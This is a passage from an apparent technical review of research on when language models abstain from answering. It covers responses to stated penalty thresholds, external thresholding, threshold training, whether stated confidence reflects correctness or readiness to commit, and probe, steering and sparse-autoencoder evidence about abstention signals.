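Neither the cost nor reasoning alone helped Qwen3.5-9B much. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it defer less often. GPT-5-mini improved with either one, perhaps because even its minimal setting involves some reasoning.

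This prompting experiment tested only one cost ratio, so it doesn't show that the models would adjust to others. Both models had been acting on predictions that were little more than 50% accurate, when they should have required 75%, so any sentence that made them more cautious would have raised their scores, whether or not they used the number in it.

### Why studies of stakes disagree

Wang and colleagues found that ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never abstained, even with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points (thresholds from 9% to 99%). But Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and Kalai and colleagues found the same for the four models they tested.

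The results in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) fell between these. The multiple-choice prompts listed the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal (meaning abstention). The four main settings were as follows, assuming that abstaining scored 0.

| Points for a correct answer | Points for a wrong answer | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 89% |
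| 1 | −4 | 80% |
| 4 | −1 | 20% |
| 8 | −1 | 11% |

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model should never abstain in the last two settings. According to Moon's summary, frontier models abstained more as the penalty grew, but still too rarely to get the best score. Wu and colleagues found irrational decisions at both high and low risk.

Model size explains some of the disagreement, but not much. In three families that Moon compared, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. OLMo 2's score on the probe rose from 0.01 with 7 billion parameters to 0.25 with 32 billion. The 32-billion version also scored 0.33 points per question at a threshold of 0.75, better than always abstaining. But with the added line, its abstention rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. A larger model knows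 more answers and may be better at the calculation, but it may still not apply the threshold to its own answers. Several of the models that Wang and colleagues found unresponsive are commercial.

Reasoning helps mainly when the model has a probability to reason about. The two models that reason at length in Wang and colleagues' study didn't adjust their abstention either. In Moon's test, a reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained 35% of the time at a threshold of 0.75 and 38% at 0.9, but the test had too few questions to rule out a modest effect. By contrast, the prompts in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments already gave the probability. Wu and colleagues improved decisions at high risk by using separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. The model could presumably use its written confidence estimate in the last step.

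The format of the prompt probably accounts for more. Wang and colleagues told the models that "ABSTAIN" would score 0, but then asked for their best answer and their confidence. A second version added an instruction to abstain if they weren't confident enough, but it still asked for a best answer, and the results barely changed. Moon's line allowed only two replies, an answer or "I abstain".

Moon also cites Ling and colleagues (2026), who found in *LLM abstention can be a prompt artifact, in addition to genuine uncertainty* that adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions, and Kim and Jung (2026), who found that an instruction to abstain had a larger effect than the size of the penalty.

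The wording of the reward matters too. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for their confidence, stated some principles of honest communication, and announced the points for each outcome. In their main test, a correct answer earned 1 point, a mistake lost 1 and an abstention earned 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, so p has to be above 0.7. The threshold would be 0.5 without the reward for abstaining, and 0.8 with the reward and a penalty of 2 points. A model that chose by expected score would therefore respond to both the reward and the penalty. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect on which questions the models answered, and Moon reads their results as showing far less sensitivity to the penalty.

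This seems to conflict with Moon's own results. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 rule, the threshold equals the reward for abstaining, but Moon found that raising the reward had little effect. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything may matter more than how much it earns. If so, these models treat the reward, much like an "Unknown" option, as a sign that abstaining is acceptable, and don't use it to calculate a threshold.

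### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model produces a useful confidence signal but doesn't compare it with the threshold, outside software can make the comparison. Wang and colleagues tried this with the models' stated confidence. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, the method raised GPT-5-nano's average score, divided by 1 plus the penalty, from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. All ten models improved, so their stated confidence contained information that could have prevented many of the losses. But all ten still scored below the 0 they would have earned by abstaining on every question.

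Moon recalibrated P(True) on the answers to the same set of questions, using a separate part of the set each time, and then applied an external threshold to it. The next table compares this method with the "I abstain" line. The scores are on the 2026 scale and show how far each method was above or below always abstaining.

| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external threshold | Score, "I abstain" line | Score, external threshold | Score, perfect selection |
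|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | +0.025 | +0.092 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | +0.008 | +0.012 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | +0.001 | +0.047 |

The software guarantees that coverage falls as the external threshold rises. The external threshold scored clearly higher at 0.5, where it allowed many more answers, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and very small at 0.9.

The recalibration also has to suit the questions. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the external threshold of 0.75 scored worse than always abstaining. The software applied the threshold correctly, but the recalibrated probabilities were too high.

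### Training a model to follow thresholds

Moon also tried to train the released OLMo 3 to apply the threshold itself. Some training examples included a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and the target was to answer only if the model's recalibrated P(True) was above that threshold. Other examples had either no rule or an instruction never to abstain, and their target was always an answer.

| Threshold in the prompt | Coverage, trained on 0.5 and 0.9 | Coverage, trained on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 |
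|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |

The model trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, the opposite of what the rule requires. Training on four thresholds corrected the order and cut inconsistent decisions from 14.6% of questions to 0.1%. The model also scored higher than always abstaining would at 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training. It still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at each unseen threshold matched the external threshold for that value no better than the one for a neighbouring value from its training. Moon ran the four-threshold version only once, and it had 50% more training examples, so the improvement may not come only from the extra thresholds.

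How often both versions answered depended on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, asking for a short reply raised coverage to about 93%. When Moon stated penalties instead of probabilities, the model trained on two thresholds answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and it did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

Moon also tested whether the model had learned to use knowledge of its own abilities, by training a second copy of OLMo 3 with targets that reflected another model's confidence. This copy chose which questions to answer about as well as the copy trained on OLMo 3's own confidence, so Moon concludes that the training taught a general sense of difficulty. In a single run with Qwen2.5-7B, however, training on the model's own confidence worked slightly better than training on another model's. The trained model also scored higher than it would have by always abstaining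 at a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had much more success, but with an easier task. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out each step of the calculation. The model read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compared the result with the cost of asking a person. They used six cost ratios from 2 to 50, which correspond to thresholds from 50% to 98%. The model made almost no errors, even on a movie-recommendation task that wasn't in its training data. When they removed the accuracy from the prompt, the model made up a figure, and its share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. A model can therefore learn to apply a threshold reliably to a number it is given, but this result doesn't show whether it can do the same with its own estimate.

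Reinforcement learning might teach both parts together. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models with a method they call reinforced hesitation in *Honesty over accuracy*. According to Moon, a single model that read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly to it. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high.

Researchers disagree about how much the training reward controls abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning the reward for abstaining gives direct control over the tradeoff between accuracy and mistakes. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a method called TruthRL to retrain models with different rewards and found that coverage barely changed. Differences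 in models and training methods may explain the conflicting results. In both studies, the developer chooses the reward before training, so neither result shows that a model responds to stakes it reads in a prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also checked what the trained models had learned. At the same coverage, 84.3% of the TruthRL models' abstentions fell on questions that the original model had answered wrongly. The figure was 84.6% for outside software that compared the meanings of the original model's repeated answers. The trained models made fewer mistakes mainly because they had become better at answering.

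### What a high abstention rate shows

A high abstention rate shows only that the prompt or the training has made the model abstain readily, not that the model compared its confidence with a threshold or abstained on the right questions. Zong and colleagues checked whether models chose the right questions by asking for a best guess after every abstention. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.2% of the questions when the prompt simply told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

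GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions under the same instruction. It withheld 88% of its wrong answers, but also 53% of its correct ones. With the full I-CALM prompt, it answered 56%, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its correct ones. The simple instruction led to a lower error rate among the answers given, but the I-CALM prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better. An external threshold on stated confidence separated them slightly better still at the same coverage.

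Ignoring a stated threshold is also weak evidence that a model has no should-I-answer variable. A model could accurately estimate its chance of being right and always compare that estimate with the same internal cut-off. It would abstain at the same rate whatever the prompt said about mistakes, and mostly on questions it would get wrong. Moon's checkpoints behaved roughly this way with the "I abstain" line. But changing the stated threshold can't distinguish such a model from one that has only learned which subjects are obscure, because neither model's decisions would change.

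## Does stated confidence report correctness or readiness to commit?

If a model uses an internal estimate to decide whether to answer, asking the model how confident it is may not reveal that estimate. A person who says "I'm sure" may mean that the evidence is good or that they intend to stand by what they said, and a model's stated confidence could be ambiguous in the same way.

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind tried to separate these possibilities in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, published in June 2026. He measured how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is correct, and how well it predicts whether the model later withholds that answer.

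### A rating first and a decision later

Each model first answered a question. In a separate prompt containing the question and its answer, it then rated how likely the answer was to be correct, either in ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining. In a third prompt, which included the answer again, the model chose whether to output it to a user or abstain. Kumaran also computed log-probability confidence from the first prompt and applied temperature scaling.

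Four models answered SimpleQA questions with four options and MMLU-Pro science questions with ten, without writing out any reasoning. In all eight combinations of model and test, the model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

The decision-truth gap is a signal's AUROC for predicting abstention minus its AUROC for predicting correctness, calculated on the same answers. The table gives both AUROCs for SimpleQA.

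| Model | Ten-class rating: correctness | Ten-class rating: abstention | Log-probability: correctness | Log-probability: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.623 | 0.765 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.673 |

For Gemma 4, the gap is 0.796 − 0.533 = +0.26 for stated confidence and −0.03 for log-probability confidence. Across 46 conditions with different models, tests, prompts and rating formats, Kumaran found an average gap of +0.16 for stated confidence. For log-probability confidence, the average over 23 conditions was not distinguishable from zero. The 46 conditions come from only eight models, so they amount to far fewer than 46 independent results.

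The ratings have a larger gap mainly because they are worse at predicting correctness. Calculated from the published figures, the median AUROC for abstention across the eight combinations is about 0.74 for the ten-class ratings and 0.72 for log-probability confidence. For correctness, the medians are about 0.60 and 0.72. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's log-probabilities predicted whether it would abstain better than its ratings did.

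The abstention prompt repeated the warning from the earlier four-phase experiment that some questions have no correct option. When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. But the median gap for the ten-class ratings was +0.13 with the warning and +0.16 without it, so the gap doesn't depend on the warning.

### Why a gap alone proves little

A signal that carries only information about correctness can also have a large gap. Model A, from the earlier three-model example, had a calibrated confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.81. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.75, its confidence predicts every decision, so the AUROC for abstention is 1 and the gap is +0.19. The gap would be smaller if the model sometimes answered at low confidence.

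Kumaran therefore compared two accounts of stated confidence. In the first, it is a noisy reading of the model's evidence that the answer is correct. In the second, it is the sum of that evidence and a readiness to commit that is unrelated to correctness. In both, the model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, so both produce a gap.

To tell the two accounts apart, he used log-probability confidence as a stand-in for the evidence of correctness. For each model and test, he fitted a straight line that predicted the rating from log-probability confidence, then subtracted the prediction from the actual rating to get a residual. For example, if the line predicts a rating of 0.7 for answers with a log-probability confidence of 0.6, such an answer rated 0.9 has a residual of +0.2. He expected the residual to predict neither correctness nor abstention under the first account, and only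 abstention under the second.

| What remains after subtraction | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class rating, without the part predicted by log-probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Log-probability, without the part predicted by the rating | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The residual rating predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77, but was weakly and inconsistently related to correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit. The extent varies a lot. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's residual kept 90% of the rating's power to predict abstention, measured as AUROC above chance, while GPT-4o's kept 17%.

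### An error shared by the rating and the decision

The residual analysis separates the two accounts less clearly than it seems to. Suppose a group of answers all have a log-probability confidence of 0.6, and 60% of them are correct. The model's own estimate is 0.1 too high for half of them and 0.1 too low for the other half, for reasons unrelated to correctness. It therefore states 0.7 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, and it abstains when its estimate is below 0.6.

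The residuals are +0.1 and −0.1. They predict every decision but don't predict correctness, a pattern Kumaran attributes to readiness. However, this model has no separate readiness. It estimates correctness with some error and acts on that estimate. Under the first account, the residual would predict neither outcome only if the errors affected the rating and not the decision. But Kumaran describes the model in that account as comparing its stated confidence, errors included, with the threshold, so the errors would affect the decision too.

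The models gave their ratings and decisions in separate runs and always chose the most probable token, so an error shared by a rating and a decision would have to be a consistent misjudgement rather than random noise. This is plausible because 76% to 84% of the models' wrong answers on SimpleQA were the option most similar to the right one, and an option that looks convincing in one prompt will probably look convincing in the next.

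Kumaran gives another argument against the first account. In several combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5, so answers with lower residual confidence were more often correct. Tied ratings could explain this, because subtracting the log-probability prediction from many identical ratings ranks those answers in reverse order of log-probability confidence.

Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro are an extreme case, because more than 98% of them were 100. The residual's AUROCs there were 0.215 for correctness and 0.177 for abstention, close to 1 minus the AUROCs for log-probability confidence (0.79 and 0.82). Kumaran excludes this case from his main tests, but ten classes also produce many ties. Ties lower both AUROCs, so they weaken the argument from reversed correctness but can't explain why the residual predicts abstention.

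The prompts may also account for some of the alignment. The rating and abstention prompts both open by showing the model an answer it "previously provided", whereas log-probability confidence comes from the prompt in which the model chose the answer. P(True) would be a useful comparison because it is also a token probability but comes from a prompt that shows the model its answer. If P(True) had the same gap, the cause would be judging a displayed answer, not stating confidence in words.

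### The same gap in reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the test with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. He used the same two question sets and added two harder ones. SuperGPQA-hard has graduate-level questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam the models wrote their own answers. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam.

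These results replicate the gap but are weaker evidence about its cause, because log-probability is a poor measure of confidence in these models. By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually settled on an answer and gives it a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. When Kumaran cut off the reasoning after 95% of its length on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro and asked for the current answer, the average probability was already above 0.99.

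He could obtain log-probabilities in only seven combinations, and in four of those, stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability confidence did. After he removed the parts of the rating related to correctness and log-probability confidence, the rating kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention. But log-probability confidence is such a weak measure of the evidence that subtracting it would leave most of the rating intact whether the rating reports correctness or readiness to commit. The prompts for the rating and for abstention also included the model's reasoning, so any doubts written there could have influenced both the rating and the decision to abstain.

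### What the activations contain before the abstention prompt

Kumaran also gave Gemma 4 a SimpleQA question, the answer options and the model's earlier answer, and recorded its activations at the next token. He then trained one probe on these activations to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would abstain when asked later.

| Probe | End of the question, before the options | Just after the answer | All three confidence measures combined |
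|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.53 | 0.66 | about 0.66 |
| Later abstention | 0.68 | 0.94 | about 0.82 |

Activations recorded before any mention of abstaining therefore predict the decision better than all the confidence measures together. Kumaran takes this as evidence that the model forms a readiness to commit once it has chosen an answer. But the earlier position comes before both the options and the answer, so part of the rise from 0.68 to 0.94 might occur while the model reads the options.

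In Gemma 3, the AUROCs after the answer were 0.95 for abstention and 0.64 for correctness. For abstention, the paper reports an AUROC of only 0.65 for the three confidence measures combined, but 0.79 for the ten-class ratings alone. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so the advantage of Gemma 3's activations over the confidence measures is probably nearer 0.15 than the reported 0.30.

The two Gemma 4 probes used nearly perpendicular directions, which Kumaran interprets as a separation between readiness and correctness. However, Gemma 4 abstained on 14.1% of its correct answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. Because abstention was so weakly related to correctness, a probe that accurately predicted abstention couldn't also predict correctness well, whatever the model was estimating.

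The answers formed two clusters along the direction that predicted abstention. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of them, close to the abstention rate of 15.3%. This looks more like a decision already made than a graded estimate. If so, the state doesn't meet the requirement that a should-I-answer variable be distinct from the decision. But the clusters may be partly an artefact, because a probe with thousands of inputs can separate the 2,000 answers it was trained on very cleanly, and it is unclear from the methods whether Kumaran plotted each answer using a probe trained without it.

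### Steering stated confidence changes abstention

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations separately over the 100 answers with the highest ratings and the 100 with the lowest, and took the difference as a direction for stated confidence. He built a second direction from log-probability confidence the same way. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so he removed from each the part it shared with the other.

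He then added what remained of the stated-confidence direction at the last token of the abstention prompt, on 200 other questions. Steering towards low confidence raised abstention above its normal level, while steering towards high confidence lowered it by a smaller amount. Kumaran suggests that the effects differ in size because Gemma 4 normally abstained on only about 15% of questions, so the rate had little room to fall. Any large change at this token could also disrupt the model and make it abstain more, which would increase the effect of steering towards low confidence and reduce the effect of steering towards high confidence. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from general disruption.

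The remaining part of the log-probability direction also changed abstention, so both signals affect the decision. In Gemma 3, the two original directions were too similar to separate (cosine similarity about 0.80), so the causal result comes from a single model.

The direction may also encode the decision to show or withhold an answer. Gemma 4's ratings differed sharply between the answers it later showed and those it withheld, so the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers probably also differed in how often they were shown. Kumaran's claim allows for this, since he argues that stated confidence and the decision come from a shared internal state, not that the rating causes the decision. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) better isolates stated confidence by comparing activations from different replies to the same question, which rules out differences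 in topic and difficulty. But the study used the resulting direction to change stated confidence and didn't test abstention.

### Is log-probability a good stand-in for the evidence?

The readiness account depends on log-probability confidence capturing most of the model's evidence that its answer is correct. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, a follow-up from July 2026, supports this for simple tasks, such as judging which of two patches has the higher contrast. When the researchers kept the difference in contrast fixed and changed irrelevant details such as position, a larger gap between the two answers' scores still meant that the chosen answer was more likely to be correct.

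As the contrast became easier to judge, this difference grew for correct choices and shrank for wrong ones, which is the pattern that statistical decision confidence predicts. In complex visual reasoning, the difference still predicted correctness but no longer showed the full pattern. The evidence for using it as a stand-in is therefore stronger for comparing patches than for the science questions in MMLU-Pro. Adler and Ma showed that the pattern can also appear in a system that doesn't compute the probability of being correct.

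Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and calculated the average probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. The answers and the models' stated confidence stayed the same.

| Confidence measure | Average AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|
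| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |

A researcher could conclude from the first row that stated confidence is the better guide to correctness, and from the second that it is the worse one. Kumaran measured the probabilities at the point where models that wrote no reasoning chose their answers, which is probably the favourable case.

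The 0.702 also shows that stated confidence can track correctness much better than it did on Kumaran's SimpleQA questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, compared with 0.56 for the same model on SimpleQA in the June study. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports 0.751 for a Gemini model on medical questions. In the same paper, adding Claude's stated confidence to a score based on the geometry of its reasoning raised the AUROC by 0.112 on MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.006 on GPQA, a set of harder science questions.

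None of these three studies asked the models to abstain. They show that stated confidence is sometimes a fairly good guide to correctness, but it might have predicted abstention even better. In the June study, GPT-oss-120B's confidence ratings on MMLU-Pro predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.77 and abstention with an AUROC of 0.96.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also examined the activations just after the answer and interpreted them differently. When they replaced these activations with those from an answer that Gemma 3 had rated lower, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations explained 38%. The researchers concluded that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Their results are compatible with either reading of the June study,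 because a judgement of fit could be an imperfect estimate of correctness, and a model could also use it to decide whether to commit.

Readiness might also be a habit of caution learned in training. Qwen 3 and GPT-4o got 65% and 64% of the SimpleQA questions right, but Qwen 3 then withheld 9% of its answers and GPT-4o withheld 72%, a difference that knowledge can't explain. Kumaran suggests that post-training may reward signals that regulate caution and style without tying them to correctness, though his experiments don't test this. He controlled for the difficulty of the SimpleQA questions, which made little difference to the ten-class ratings, but not for their topic or wording, so a learned reluctance to answer certain kinds of question could lower both the rating and the willingness to commit.

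No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison by October 2026. The nearest replication is the four-phase experiment, in which Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence predicted abstention independently of log-probability confidence. In contrast, the models Wang and colleagues tested often answered when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering under the penalty in the prompt. Both findings can be true, because stated confidence can predict which answers a model is most likely to withhold even if the model almost never withholds one.

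### One model, several calibration curves

A model has a different calibration curve for each way of measuring its confidence. The next table gives the ECE for two of the models in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

| Model and test | Ten-class rating | Rating from 0 to 100 | Log-probability, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
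| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.408 | 0.504 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.246 | 0.276 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.087 | 0.318 | 0.058 |

The last column has an advantage because Kumaran corrected the log-probabilities but not the ratings. But the two kinds of rating also disagree. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3's ten-class and numerical ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.03, although the model was prompted both times to rate how likely the same answers were to be correct.

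Token probabilities don't have a single calibration curve either. In Kim and Kang's study, average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that produced the answer. The models were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the other prompt. The average ECE was almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308, so it doesn't show that the errors have opposite signs. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence for the same questions.

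If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit, its calibration curve shows how often the model is right at each level of readiness. The curve can look excellent when most answers are correct. Gemini 3 Flash got 94% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.011. Rating every answer "Almost certain", which counts as 0.95, would have given about the same ECE. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got 32% right with an ECE of 0.476, so if nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average rating was still about 0.8.

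Recalibrating the ratings would correct these averages for each test, but it would not turn readiness into an estimate of correctness.

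## Which internal signals and components decide whether a model answers?

When researchers look inside a model for a variable that represents whether it should answer, they have to distinguish whether the question has an answer, whether the model knows it, and whether the model will give one. The invented cases below show how these can differ.

| Question | Has an answer? | Does the model know it? | Does it give an answer? |
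|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | Yes | No | Yes, an invented name |
| The same question, put to a cautious model that has learned about Sugeno | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who will receive the Rosenblatt Award in 2050? | Not yet | No | Yes, an invented name |

A should-I-answer variable would mainly have to track whether the model can answer the question correctly. A signal that only detects unanswerable questions would stop the model from answering the 2050 question but not the 2010 one. If a signal only predicts whether the model will answer, it may just be the decision itself.

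### What probes recover

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes to predict whether four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters had answered correctly. The models wrote their answers freely, so the researchers could compare different positions in the text, including the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and the part of the reply that contains the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models.

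| Signal | Trivia, Mistral 7B | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Mathematics, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The probe at the end of the question is the most relevant to the decision to answer, because a model's first few words usually determine whether it answers or abstains. From the activations at that point, the probe predicts moderately well whether the answer will be right. As with P(IK), this may partly reflect how hard the question is for any model. The probe at the answer predicts much better, but by then the model is already answering.

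When a probe trained on one task was tested on another, it usually predicted correctness no better than the model's token scores did. The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling different kinds of facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals of correctness and no universal one. That is reasonable, but a probe might also fail to transfer because it learned something specific to its training questions and missed a more general signal.

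The researchers also sampled 30 replies to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns in the replies. The probes were good at identifying questions that produced many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but poor at identifying those on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). The internal signal is therefore weakest for mistakes that repeated sampling also misses.

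Another probe identified questions that the model declined in at least half of its replies, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. But it read activations from a reply the model had already written, so it may only have detected that the reply was an abstention. The data for the correctness probes excluded abstentions, so those results don't show whether the signal affects the decision to answer.

An informal analysis of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compared how well a probe could detect unanswerable questions with how often the model abstained on them. It used SelfAware, a set of 3,369 questions, of which 1,031 have no definite answer for reasons such as being subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A probe at the last token of the prompt separated these from the answerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds) of 97.4%. The model abstained on only 24.4%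 of the unanswerable questions.

By the published counts, the model also abstained on 27.4% of the answerable questions (641 of 2,337). Its decisions were therefore almost unrelated to answerability, even though a probe could read answerability from its activations. Some of the abstentions on answerable questions may have been sensible, because the model may not have known the answers.

The probe's accuracy may reflect differences in style between SelfAware's answerable questions, which came from existing trivia and research sets, and its unanswerable ones, which were compiled separately. The analysis also reports that a probe for correct abstentions reached only 74.1% accuracy, and suggests that the model encodes its abstention weakly. But if that probe was scored on all the questions, predicting a correct abstention for every unanswerable question would have reached about 87%, so the 74.1%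 would understate what the activations contain.

The probe scored the unanswerable questions that the model answered as slightly more unanswerable than the ones it declined. This may be because many subjective or hypothetical questions invite a discussion, which a model can reasonably offer. A small language model labelled each reply as an answer or an abstention, and only 15 of these labels were checked by hand.

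### Why a readable signal may go unused

Even where activations carry information about correctness, a model may ignore it. Suppose the residual stream consists of just two numbers. The first, k, is 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The second, h, is 1 for topics on which training taught the model to hold back, and 0 for other topics. Later layers calculate

abstention score = 2h + 0k − 1

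and the model abstains if the score is above 0. A probe can read k perfectly, but changing k never changes the decision, whereas changing h always does. If the model happens to know little about the topics on which it holds back, k will also predict its abstentions quite well.

Researchers can use a signal even if the model doesn't. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a model's stored knowledge changed the direction of its activations as it processed a question. They used this measurement to adjust the confidence of each answer, and a rule outside the model withheld answers that were too uncertain. On average across six datasets, 75% of the remaining answers were correct.

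Orgad and colleagues similarly used their probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The activations therefore contained information that didn't determine what the model usually generated. But like the probe for tool use, this one may have combined information that the model never combines.

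Interventions are a better test of whether a model uses a signal. Adding a signal shows that the model can respond to it, but a large enough addition may change behaviour in ways that never occur normally. Removing a signal is usually better evidence that the model relies on it.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did both. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature and is active if it contributes to the sum.

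The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. For each feature, they then calculated

separation = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

A feature active on 85% of the unknown entities and 5% of the known ones would score 0.80. The score for features that detect known entities is the known share minus the unknown share.

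The best features worked for all four kinds of entity and appeared in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The features for unknown entities were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features seem to track whether a name is familiar.

To test whether these features affect abstention (which the paper calls "knowledge refusal"), the researchers altered them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain almost every time. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention slightly. It also led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, whereas the unaltered model had abstained. Strengthening the unknown-entity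 feature in a question about a famous player made the model abstain.

They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. If a component writes w to the residual stream and d is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the altered component writes

w − (w · d)d

For example, if w = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the component now writes (0, 4), which is w without the part along d. After this change, the model abstained much less often, which is good evidence that it normally uses the direction when it declines to answer about unfamiliar names.

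The evidence from strengthening the features is weaker. The researchers added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, far longer than those used to steer Gemma 3. They did compare the results with those from ten random features, which helps distinguish a specific effect from general disruption. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The features affect recall as well as abstention. Attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and some of them bring facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to famous names. The model may therefore have abstained because it could no longer retrieve the answer, rather than because the feature directly controls abstention.

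Recognising a name is also different from knowing a particular fact. A model may be able to give LeBron James's date of birth but not the name of his primary school teacher. An estimate based on the name alone would be the same for both questions.

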